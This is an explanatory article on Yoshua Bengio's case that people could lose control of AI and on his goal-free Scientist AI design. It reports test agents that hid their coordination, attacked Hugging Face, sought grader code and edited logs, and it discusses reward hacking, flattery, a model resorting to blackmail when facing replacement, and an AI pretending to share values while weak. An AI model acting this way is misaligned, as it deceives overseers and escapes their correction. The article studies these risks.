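# Yoshua Bengio on losing control of AI, and his proposal for a Scientist AI without goals

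## How Bengio changed his mind about AI risk

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a professor at the Université de Montréal. He helped found deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for that work. Since 2023 he has argued that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. As an alternative, he has proposed a system that predicts and explains but pursues no goals, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

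Bengio took up neural networks as a graduate student in the 1980s, when few researchers expected much of them. He finished his doctorate at McGill University in 1991, did postdoctoral work at MIT and AT&T Bell Laboratories, and joined the Montreal faculty in 1993. He later founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. In November 2026, CBS News introduced him in *We're racing towards huge dangers* as the most cited scientist alive. He has also spent much of the past few years summarizing other people's evidence. He chaired an international scientific report on AI safety with a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, as he recounts in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, and he co-chairs a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations with the journalist Maria Ressa.

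### The basic terms

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that produces text. Developers first train it to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, from which it picks up language and a great deal of knowledge. Then they apply reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which they score the model's behavior and gradually adjust the network to make high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely. In a post for general readers, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes three uses of reinforcement learning. Developers reward a model for reasoning its way to answers that someone can check, for completing tasks with software tools, and for responding in ways that human raters approve of. The rewards stop when training ends, but the system continues to behave as if it were still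 receiving them.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes that people have set for it or trained it to prefer. Agency comes in degrees. A model has little when it answers a question as a chatbot, and much more when a programmer wraps it in code that lets it browse the web, run programs and keep trying until a task is done. Words like "prefer" and "try" are shorthand, and Bengio says explicitly that his argument doesn't depend on any claim about consciousness.

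Misalignment is a mismatch between what people intend an AI system to do and what it pursues. Bengio's favorite comparison is a contract. A company can't list every circumstance its supplier might meet, so the supplier can follow the letter of the agreement and still defeat its purpose, even if it fully understands that purpose. Greater intelligence alone therefore doesn't remove the problem.

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans in every domain. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

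### What changed in 2023

Before 2023, Bengio had worked on harms of AI such as discrimination, AI-enabled weapons and the concentration of power. He had also helped create the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI. But he had set aside the possibility that AI systems might escape human control, because he thought machines capable of this were a long way off.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed that estimate. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted on 24 June 2023, Bengio says he had previously expected superhuman intelligence in 20 to 100 years and now expected it in 5 to 20. He called the new range a 95% confidence interval. Counted from that June, it runs from 2028 to 2043. The FAQ is a dialogue with an imaginary skeptic. When the skeptic says nobody could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, Bengio's answer begins, "I used to think exactly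 like this."

He revised his estimate partly because he was surprised by how much more capable AI systems became when companies combined the methods behind ChatGPT, which he knew well and which were not revolutionary, with far more data and computing power. He also thought the main missing piece was deliberate reasoning, saw several research groups working on it, and believed from his own research that a breakthrough might be close. He treated this as an extrapolation, writing in the same FAQ that superhuman AI could still be decades away and that he hoped it was. But governments are slow, and if the short end of the range was even plausible, they had little time to prepare.

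Three documents from 2023 mark Bengio's change of mind. On 22 May he published the essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which sets out step by step how an AI system could become catastrophically dangerous. He answered objections to this view in a June FAQ and presented his case to the US Senate in July. He also signed a one-sentence public statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction, as BetaKit noted in *Yoshua Bengio warns of "catastrophic risks" of agentic AI*.

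Three years later, Bengio gave a less flattering account of why he had taken so long to change his mind, in an open letter to the staff of AI companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He writes that he had minimized the arguments of colleagues who warned him because he "couldn't face the fact" that his life's work could do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, because he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. When he accepted that the risks might be real, he told himself that they were remote and that other people would find the fixes.

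In 2023 Bengio described the evidence that changed his mind, and in 2026 he explained why earlier warnings had not. The later account is a recollection, though, and it comes in a letter meant to persuade people who may be in the position he describes. It is some evidence of how an expert can discount a risk, but not of how large the risk is, which has to be judged from the argument itself.

### The Senate testimony of July 2023

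Bengio testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law on 25 July 2023, at a hearing the Senate published as *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). The other witnesses were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Bengio made his case in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he later revised for the *Harvard Data Science Review* as *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024).

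He described three routes to major harm. One is deliberate misuse. A model trained on molecular biology can help design a medicine or a weapon, and AI lets people without the expertise do such work. In the extreme case, an autonomous system would order DNA online and hire people who would assemble a pathogen without realizing it.

Another risk is accidental harm from AI that people use as a tool. Bengio's everyday example is a loan-granting algorithm that has learned a racial bias from its data. His more serious example is a military system. Human operators tend to follow a computer's recommendations, which could be disastrous in a nuclear crisis if the system is subtly misaligned.

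The remaining route is loss of control, which he said could emerge "in as little as a few years." It begins when an AI system has a goal that includes or implies its own continued operation. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a system that cannot finish its task if someone switches it off has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever the task is. Researchers call a subgoal that is useful for almost any final goal an instrumental goal. Bengio thought developers could not simply correct the original goal whenever it proved faulty, because people tend to find loopholes only after something has exploited them, and a superhuman system's first exploit might do irreparable damage.

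To explain how software could do physical harm, Bengio asked the senators to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account. He asked whether it would be impossible for the AI to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud or trading, pay people to run errands, or manipulate an election. Safety would require every one of these to be impossible, he argued, and nobody could guarantee that. The argument puts the burden of proof on whoever calls the system safe. It doesn't show that a superhuman system would do any of these things. It also depends heavily on the system being superhuman, so it gives readers who doubt that such systems are coming little reason to be afraid.

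Bengio then named four factors that governments can influence and added a dozen specific policies. He didn't assign each policy to a factor, but most fit under one.

| Factor | What it covers | Policies Bengio suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who may work with powerful AI, and under what oversight | Licenses for companies and people; limits on sharing the code and trained models of the most capable systems; ethics boards in laboratories |
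| Misalignment | Whether the system acts as its operators intend | Documented safety analysis before training, before deployment and afterwards; strict requirements or bans on highly advanced systems at risk of developing their own goals |
| Raw intellectual power | Algorithms, computing power and data | Registration of systems above a set amount of training compute; records of the size and scope of datasets |
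| Scope of actions | How much the system can affect the world, and how well society can defend itself | Limits on internet and tool use; screening of dangerous requests; labels on AI-generated content; in-person identification for social media and email accounts; monitoring of sensitive biotechnology |

Bengio also made three broader requests. First, he wanted national and multilateral regulation with mandatory standards, independent audits and criminal penalties, and more scrutiny than medicines or nuclear power receive. Second, he wanted much more open research on AI safety and governance. Third, he wanted governments to fund countermeasures against rogue AI, meaning autonomous systems that could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity. Some of that defensive work would have to be classified, and he proposed spreading it across several secure laboratories in different countries,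 ideally run by independent nonprofits, so that no single government or company could control it. He also called for a worldwide treaty and a UN agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Bengio wanted to hold back AI systems at risk of developing their own goals until there was clear evidence that they were safe, and he gave reinforcement learning as his example. But according to his September 2026 post, companies now use reinforcement learning to teach their leading models to reason, act and please their users.

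That December, Bengio gave the Senate a separate document, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for a forum on AI risk. He now emphasized that developers of potentially catastrophic systems should bear the burden of proof. They would have to demonstrate safety before full training and deployment, as a drug company must before selling a drug, and a regulator would have an off-switch.

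### What he did not claim in 2023

Bengio was less alarmed in these documents than he later became. He wrote in the May essay that highly dangerous systems beyond human control "do not currently exist." In the FAQ he said that even Auto-GPT, a program that turned ChatGPT into a crude agent, was not yet dangerous, because ChatGPT was not smarter than people. He told the senators that no advanced system was demonstrably safe against loss of control, which is a weaker and more defensible claim than saying that any of them was about to escape.

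Bengio was "quite confident" that people could build superhuman systems that were both useful and safe, if they were willing to build them without agency. Such a system would answer questions but have no goals of its own. But he recognized that someone could wrap it in a program that prompted it for the next action and then carried that action out, as Auto-GPT had done with ChatGPT. A safe design would therefore need laws and institutions as well.

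In comments to a US advisory committee on AI, Bengio tentatively expected misuse to threaten democracy and national security within one to three years. He said loss of control could come "in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty."

### His position in autumn 2026

By September 2026, Bengio was talking about what AI had already done as well as what it might do. In July, a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an AFP interview that The Korea Times published as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said humanity was "losing control" of the technology and compared governing it to controlling nuclear arms. He granted that the destruction of humanity was an extreme outcome, but said that shutting down a banking system would be serious enough.

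The phrase covers more here than it did in 2023. It includes agents that escape control for a time, by breaking out of a test and attacking another company's computers, as well as systems that nobody can stop. Bengio links the two by arguing that the same training produces both, so such behavior could become more severe as capabilities grow. At a meeting at UN headquarters that month, which the Manila Times covered in *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he said serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act. Those are three of his four factors from 2023. He said it is "almost certain" that some systems will be smart enough to get through our defenses if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved.

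In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. He had raised the same three at the United Nations a year earlier. This time he asked governments to license frontier AI (the most capable systems) as they license medicine and aviation, and to make developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. Companies would have to report security incidents under a common definition and carry liability insurance. He also wanted the scientists who assess the technology to be independent of the companies, and he wanted international agreements to guarantee designs that are safe from the start.

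Company executives briefed the Council at the same meeting, BNN Bloomberg reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio later said that the speeches by Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been very similar to his own. The governments disagreed more, with the United States rejecting international controls and China calling for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). A week before the meeting, President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes."

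This may be why the open letter of 8 October appeals to researchers. Bengio writes there that he does not believe sufficient regulation is on track to arrive in time, and he asks people who truly prioritize safety to leave frontier companies. He argues that no country or company is prepared to build such systems safely, and so rejects the companies' reasons for racing: that China must not get there first, and that each firm trusts only itself to use the technology well. He also writes that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, a much harder line than the "prudence" he had urged on the Senate.

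I suspect many of the letter's readers would accept Bengio's description of the race and still hesitate to leave. He concedes that staff inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, but answers that their safety work is not slowing the race enough. That may well be true, but the race wouldn't necessarily be any safer if the most cautious people left, and the companies might replace them with people who worry less. The case for leaving is stronger if there is somewhere better to do the work. Bengio has a stake in that argument, because he presents LawZero as such a place and says it lacks time and people like them.

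## His argument that people could lose control of AI

Bengio structured his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* almost like a proof, with two hypotheses and three claims, which makes it easy to see where someone could disagree. He concludes only that people could build a potentially rogue AI, not that they will. The FAQ he posted a month later fills in several steps and adds a formula for the risk.

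### The hypotheses and the claims

The first hypothesis is that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. Bengio says that anyone who rejects this must believe that intelligence needs a supernatural ingredient, or deny that intelligence consists of computations that could run on other hardware.

The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people. It could read the whole internet. It could also copy itself onto many machines and pool what the copies learned, since computers exchange information vastly faster than people can talk. Bengio concedes that evolution gave brains some tricks for learning that AI still lacks. But evolution was limited to about 12 watts per brain, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses around a million.

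The size of the advantage AI would get from speed and memory is uncertain, since they help more with some problems than with others. In his 2024 follow-up, Bengio argued that AI wouldn't need to beat people at everything. If one system matched the best AI researchers, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies continuously, and the copies might advance AI from human level to superintelligence in months.

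Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, accepts that AI will surpass people in most domains but expects it to stay under their control, CoinGeek reported. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to a Korean news site (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software, and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly.

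This is a big exception, because people use software skills both to build AI and to break into computers. But if LeCun is right that progress will be gradual, that would matter a great deal. In the FAQ, Bengio says he worries most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm, scales it up and gets a system far ahead of all others. He grants that society would have a chance to adapt if progress were slow enough.

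The three claims build on the hypotheses:

1. People could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals autonomously. Reinforcement learning already produces goal-directed systems, so superintelligence is the only missing ingredient. Bengio doesn't raise an objection to this claim in the essay. In the FAQ, his skeptic says nobody has solved the problem of getting AI to invent its own subgoals, and he answers that existing algorithms already find them, though not the best ones.
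2. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity. Asked to fix climate change, for example, it might design a virus that kills much of the population. The objection is that harm may never come and that researchers may learn to align such systems. Bengio agrees, but replies that they haven't learned yet, and that a slight misalignment could grow into a serious one if the AI is much more powerful than the people it serves.
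3. People could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know how to build superintelligence. Two decades of safety research suggest that alignment is difficult, so failure is clearly possible. The objection is that "could" doesn't mean "will." Bengio agrees again, and then describes how people might do it on purpose or by accident.

The second claim is about potentially rogue AI, which Bengio defines as AI that *could* behave catastrophically. The term therefore includes systems that never hurt anyone.

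Building a rogue AI also wouldn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe. A rogue superintelligence might face people who, unlike those in 2023, have superhuman AI systems of their own, and those systems might stop it. A catastrophe would also require that nobody can build a defensive AI they trust, that attack is much easier than defense, or that the rogue system gets a long head start.

Bengio left this step out of the essay but discussed it in the FAQ. He agrees there that a large and varied set of safe AIs would help against a rogue AI of similar intelligence, and proposes that an international organization build a safe AI for defense. He argues, however, that someone has to make a safe AI first, and that the sudden jump he fears would leave the others behind. This answer is reasonable, but it makes his conclusion depend on two more predictions, about alignment and about how fast AI will advance.

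### How someone might build one

The simplest way people could lose control of AI is for someone to cause it deliberately. A few people in any society want to kill on a large scale, and Bengio thinks we are protected mainly because they lack the means. Building a nuclear bomb takes enormous capital and expertise, and each one destroys a city or a region. Someone who had a superintelligent AI could tell it what to do in plain language. He points out that developers trained ChatGPT to refuse bad requests, but users found ways around the restrictions within a few months. LeCun said in Seoul that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That helps against casual misuse, but it helps less if a determined person has a copy of the model and can retrain it.

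People could also lose control of an AI without anyone having bad intentions. For example, an army might order an AI to destroy the enemy's computer networks. The AI may work out that it needs more data and experience first, and that the enemy's people are in its way. Getting the data and experience and dealing with those people would then be instrumental goals, the kind of subgoals Bengio had described to the Senate.

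LeCun's best-known objection, as The Decoder reported it, is that people confuse intelligence with dominance. He argues that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss, because wanting to dominate is a separate drive. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligent machines will crave power, but Bengio's argument doesn't depend on that, because control is useful for almost any goal. His argument does require a system that pursues its goal hard enough, and for long enough, for extra control to be worth having. An assistant that finishes a short task and stops may never meet that condition.

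The third route is wireheading, in which an AI cheats by taking control of its own reward. AI researchers borrowed the name from an experiment in which scientists wired an animal's brain so that pressing a lever produced pleasure, and the animal pressed the lever until it starved. Bengio worries that such an AI would act mainly to keep the reward coming and give little weight to its instructions not to harm people.

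He compares such systems to corporations. Society wants companies to supply useful things without hurting anyone, but that is hard to write down as a rule, so we tell them to maximize profit within the law. Companies then find loopholes, and more powerful companies find more of them. Some form monopolies, some pollute and pay the fine because it costs less than stopping, and some lobby to change the law, which Bengio considers a kind of wireheading.

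The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, since governments did pass antitrust and environmental laws, and corporations haven't destroyed us. Bengio replies, as he did to the Senate, that we might not get many tries at closing loopholes with a superintelligence.

The last route is competition. Companies and armies try many designs and keep the ones that work best. Bengio expects these to be increasingly autonomous, because a system that can act also learns faster, so a dangerous AI could emerge without anyone wanting one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) provides some evidence for a narrower version of this idea. It finds that reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly, can arise when developers retrain a model, revise its written instructions, or merely select among its outputs, so selection alone can favor cheating. But customers also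 prefer software that does what they ask, so competition may favor obedience too, at least where customers can tell whether the software did what they asked.

### Whether we could control something smarter than us

Bengio's underlying worry is what happens to the less intelligent party. In the FAQ, he notes that more than 900 species have gone extinct in the past 500 years. He borrows Stuart Russell's example of gorillas, which we are driving toward extinction as a side effect of pursuing other things we want, even though we have nothing against them.

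People train AI, whereas gorillas didn't design or train humans. Bengio would say this advantage is smaller than it seems, because engineers design how a system learns but don't directly design what it ends up doing.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call striking a deal with an AI a "distinct and hopeful possibility," but they think it depends on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each can destroy the other. If one of them found a way to win with near certainty, that reason for peace would be gone. Similarly, an AI bent on preserving itself might cooperate while it was weak, and even pretend to share our values, then stop once it no longer needed us.

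Bengio and his co-authors compare AI to an invasive species, which moves into another species' niche and outcompetes it, because companies are designing AI to do the things people do. They find the comparison with predators and prey too comforting, because a predator needs some prey to survive.

I give this argument less weight than I would if there were only two parties, because there would be many people and AI systems with different goals, and weaker parties can ally against a stronger one. Bengio says in the FAQ that democracy works partly this way. But an alliance would help much less against a system far ahead of everyone else, so the strength of the argument again depends largely on whether AI progress comes in a jump.

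### Why not unplug it, isolate it or tell it to behave?

Bengio argues in the FAQ that you can only unplug an AI if you notice the danger in time and know where the AI is running. Its power might grow quickly or without anyone noticing, and software is easy to copy. He adds that some people would depend on its services and resist switching it off.

Bengio accepts that isolating an AI system, by keeping it off every network, is one useful precaution. But somebody still has to talk to the system, and it could manipulate that person. Someone could also steal the model. Companies also have a financial incentive not to isolate AI, because they make money by connecting it to as many customers as they can.

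Instructing an AI not to harm us has the same problem as Bengio's contracts, and he later made the point more precise. Suppose an AI has a goal G and a safety instruction S that roughly describes what it must not do. If there is an easy way to achieve G that satisfies every reading of S, there is no problem. If there isn't, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find a reading of S that fits the words but defeats their purpose.

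LeCun thinks better engineering can deal with such problems. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he wants systems with explicit objectives and built-in guardrails, and he compares the risk to that of flying. Aviation is a fair example of people making a dangerous technology very safe. But unlike an airplane, a system searching for the best way to reach a goal may in effect search for gaps in its guardrails.

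### The risk formula

The FAQ also contains a poll, which Bengio recommends taking before and after reading the arguments. It asks for four probabilities, all on the assumption that society and its regulations don't change in any relevant way:

- P_A is the probability that within ten years we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- P_B is the probability that, if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
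- P_C is the probability that, if A happens, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- P_D is the probability that existing defenses will protect us even if A happens and then B or C does.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately:

P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which are illustrative numbers and not Bengio's. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the chance of at least one is 0.75. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.75 and by 0.2 (1 − 0.8) gives 9%.

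The estimated risk is very sensitive to P_D. It falls to about 2% if our defenses work 95% of the time instead of 80%, and rises to 22.5% if they work half the time. The May essay leaves out this step, which is probably the hardest of the four to estimate. The formula also holds only if B and C are independent. The risk would be 6% if they always happened together and 12% if they never did.

Bengio suggests multiplying each expert's three factors to get a risk, then averaging the risks across many experts. If one expert gives 0.9 for each factor and another gives 0.1, their risks are 72.9% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. Averaging the factors first and then multiplying would give only 12.5%.

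He adds in passing that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much." That depends on how many people would try something terrible. Suppose a million people have access, each equally likely to try and each deciding independently, and a government cuts the number to a thousand:

| Chance that a given person tries | Chance that someone tries, with 1,000,000 people | With 1,000 people | Reduction |
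|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.001% | about 1,000-fold |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | about 100-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | less than 2-fold |

So Bengio is right if would-be attackers are very rare, but not if they are common. In the 9% example, the cut reduces the risk about 540-fold if B and C both come from many independent people.

That is still a huge improvement, but the model overstates it in one respect by treating the people who keep their access as a random sample. Vetting might remove most of the murderous ones, which would make P_B even smaller. But it would probably leave the leading companies and armies, which Bengio says are under the most pressure to build autonomous agents. Limiting access would therefore reduce the risk from malice much more than the risk from accidents.

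### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2023 Bengio had to argue mostly from analogies and hypothetical cases. By September 2026, when he published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he had real incidents to explain, above all the attack on Hugging Face that July.

OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills. Over a week, 1,206 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, as Santos Paulo (2026) recounts in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, and agents tried to edit their activity logs to hide what they had done. According to Platformer, OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate for six days, and they wrote a 91-page report.

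The agents mostly seem to have been trying to raise their own scores. METR used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the AI labeled 97 as seeking the grading program's code or information about it, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). A similar case had occurred in June, when OpenAI agents used an obscure German wiki to swap answers and tips for getting around their restrictions, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472*.

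Bengio traces this behavior to both stages of training. A model first learns to imitate text written by people pursuing goals, and it picks up some of those goals. Reinforcement learning then makes it search for whatever scores well. If it scores well by winning human approval, it will often flatter people rather than tell them the truth. Self-preservation can emerge because it helps a model achieve other goals, and it is also common in the human writing that models imitate. Agents whose goals overlap have a reason to communicate and cooperate. Bigger models with more training search better, so he advises asking what a rational goal-seeker would do.

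According to Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, Bengio argues that a trainer may think a good score rewards one behavior when it also rewards another that nobody noticed.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He calls the incidents "totally preventable" and blames leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test software. The mathematician Ann Dooms, in a piece published by the Brussels university VUB, also blames technical blunders and says talking about AI as if it were human hides them. But she thinks the remedy includes a better reward function and perhaps a new way of developing agents, which is close to Bengio's diagnosis.

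Rao describes the wider dispute as one between people who see the birth of a machine civilization and people who see an ordinary security failure. I don't think we have to choose. Bad sandboxes explain how the agents got out, and Bengio's account explains why so many of them then went looking for the grader. If the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked, then OpenAI asked for something it didn't want, which is misalignment as Bengio defines it. But this was a hacking test, which makes it less surprising that the agents hacked something.

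The incident did change some minds. The economist Joshua Gans had argued that AI should not be slowed down until there was evidence of harm. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) says that this evidence now exists.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence for the middle steps of Bengio's argument, that companies build goal-directed agents and that these agents find loopholes in their rewards and adopt subgoals nobody gave them. It also supports his doubts about isolation. The evidence on self-preservation is weaker. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to earn a grade rather than preserve themselves. Researchers have seen a model resort to blackmail when it faced replacement, but *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) lists that result as coming from a simulated workplace.

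The incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, or about whether our defenses would hold against it. In the June case, the agents' activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened. Bengio's argument is about systems that could prevent such an intervention.

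## The design of Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Bengio sketched an alternative in *AI Scientists*, two weeks before he published his essay on rogue AI. He imagined an AI modeled on a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. It would look for theories that explain the data and leave the acting to people. He argued that if AI could be useful without acting on its own, people could benefit from it without solving alignment first.

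In the text Bengio posted on 7 May 2023, one system both built theories and answered questions. The version now on his website splits that system into an "AI Scientist," which only generates theories, and an "AI Agent," which learns from the AI Scientist and answers questions. He called the second system an agent because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then carry out the answer. In a follow-up post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he concentrated on getting the strongest possible safety guarantees.

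In the full proposal, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2025, the question answerer became part of the Scientist AI and was called the "inference machine." It estimates the same quantity as the "AI Agent" in the blog post, so Bengio has described much the same component both as an agent and as part of a system that isn't one. Which description fits depends largely on how people use its answers.

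The 2025 proposal starts from the view that reinforcement learning and imitation both give AI systems goals that nobody intended. Bengio later applied the same diagnosis to the Hugging Face attack. Reinforcement learning can produce such goals even when the reward is right. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Bengio and his co-authors also compare reward training to teaching a bear cub tricks in exchange for fish, which works until the bear is big enough to take the fish.

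When an AI is trained by imitation, a prompt can bring out a character who lies or wants to survive. Better rewards wouldn't remove the goals that come from imitation, and dropping rewards would leave a system that still imitates people. Bengio therefore proposes replacing both imitation and rewards.

### The three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three "pillars," each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Bengio and colleagues claim an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they fear, so removing any one should prevent most kinds of loss of control.

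Bengio and his colleagues compare a mind without affordances to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot move. Many such patients can still blink, though, and the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid. A question-answering AI is in a similar position, because it can't do anything itself but its users act on its answers.

A chess program is goal-directed because it chooses moves that help it win, and it may play better than any human. It is harmless because it can only move pieces and its knowledge is limited to chess.

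The distinction between having and lacking goals is less clear for an ordinary classifier, such as a program that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased. The authors say the program has no preference if its developers simply train it to give high probability to the correct labels, but does have one if they count one class double. A hospital might want that extra weight, since missing a tumor is worse than a false alarm. Few people would call the resulting program an agent, because it has a preference in this sense but makes no plans. Bengio still wants the predictor to report the plain probability, and people to express how much they fear a tumor by choosing the threshold at which they act.

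A raw language model, before developers tune it to follow instructions, also counts as having no goals, because it only predicts how human text continues. But if a prompt describes someone with a goal, the model will write what such a person would write. This is the most worrying of the four examples for Bengio's purposes, because a user can supply the missing goal through the prompt.

The authors say restricting one pillar should be enough, but they restrict two as a backup, because agency comes in degrees and a restriction might only partly work. The training is meant to leave the Scientist AI without goals. Its affordances are also small, since it can only compute probabilities, and it keeps no memory between questions. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's more recent overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, makes a slightly weaker claim, that removing one pillar "substantially reduces"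 the risk.

The backup is not fully independent, because the same imperfect training that might give the system a hidden goal would also leave it some freedom in its answers. Bengio and colleagues say the system has no room to choose its output because each question has one correct probability, but that is true only if training succeeds completely.

### From theories to probabilities

The Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes theories about what causes what, stated in ordinary or formal language. The inference machine estimates the probability of an answer to a question by averaging over those theories. Later documents use other names for roughly the same parts. Fornasiere and colleagues call them the generator and the estimator, while Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call them the Explainer and the Predictor.

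The design separates the world model from the inference machine because describing how the world works is often much simpler than working out what follows from it. The rules of Go fit on one page, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. A program with the rules can generate unlimited practice games, which is how AI surpassed the human players it had once imitated. Similarly, the world model could generate imaginary cases to train the inference machine, which would then need less real data. This should work if the theories in the world model are good, but wrong theories would produce wrong practice cases, which is one reason to keep several theories.

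The averaging follows the rules of Bayesian probability. Each theory gets a weight, which depends on how well it predicts the data and how short it is:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Each additional bit of length halves a theory's weight. The probability of an answer is then the weighted average of its probability under each theory, taken over all the theories.

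Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and one is three bits shorter. The shorter theory gets 2³, or 8, times the weight of the other, so the weights are 8/9 and 1/9. An AI agent now proposes an action. According to the shorter theory, the chance that it causes harm is 1%. According to the longer theory, it is 60%. The average is:

8/9 × 1% + 1/9 × 60% ≈ 7.6%

A guardrail set to block any action with a risk above 5% would stop this one, but a system that kept only the more likely theory would put the risk at 1% and allow it. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training often produces this overconfidence, because a network that settles on one good explanation scores just as well as one that keeps several.

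A small change to this example would reverse the decision. If the longer theory were four bits longer instead of three, the average would be about 4.5% and the guardrail would allow the action. The number of bits depends on the language in which the system writes its theories, and the authors say how to choose this language is an important question. They also propose a stricter rule, which blocks an action if it is dangerous under any sufficiently plausible interpretation of the safety instructions. A similar rule for theories would block the action in both cases, but it would also cause more false alarms.

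The threshold also has to be much lower than 5% for an agent that takes many actions. Ten independent actions, each with a risk just under 5%, give about a 40% chance of at least one harmful result. To keep the total risk of a thousand such actions below 1%, the guardrail would have to limit each one to about 0.001%. In his 2023 post, Bengio called for a "tiny" threshold and said it would guarantee the safety of a particular action, but that guarantee doesn't extend to a long series of actions.

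### Why more computing power should make it safer

Bengio and his co-authors claim that the Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, whereas today's agents may become more dangerous. More computing power lets an agent search harder for a way to score well, which makes it more likely to find a loophole. The Scientist AI's training objective would have a single best solution, which is to give exactly the probabilities that follow from the data and the preference for short theories. More computing power should bring it closer to that solution.

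The guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited computing power. The authors don't prove how close a real system would get, and a network of any practical size will make mistakes. They would therefore estimate the likely error and make the guardrail stricter when that error is large.

The hardest mistake to catch is the system's failure to generate a relevant theory. If it never found the longer theory in the example, it would report a risk of 1%, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the omission. The authors compare the search for theories to a visually impaired person's attempt to find every mountain in the world with an altimeter. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. That would help more with familiar dangers than with new ones.

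Each question has one right answer unless it assumes something impossible. The calculation then divides zero by zero, and any answer is as good as another. A system with a hidden agenda could exploit this, so the guardrail should reject such questions, and possibly those with very improbable premises.

Even a perfect solution would be correct only relative to the data. More computing power can't supply facts that nobody has recorded, and it makes the system more useful to everyone, including people who want to do harm. "Safer" here therefore means safer from the system's own errors and goals.

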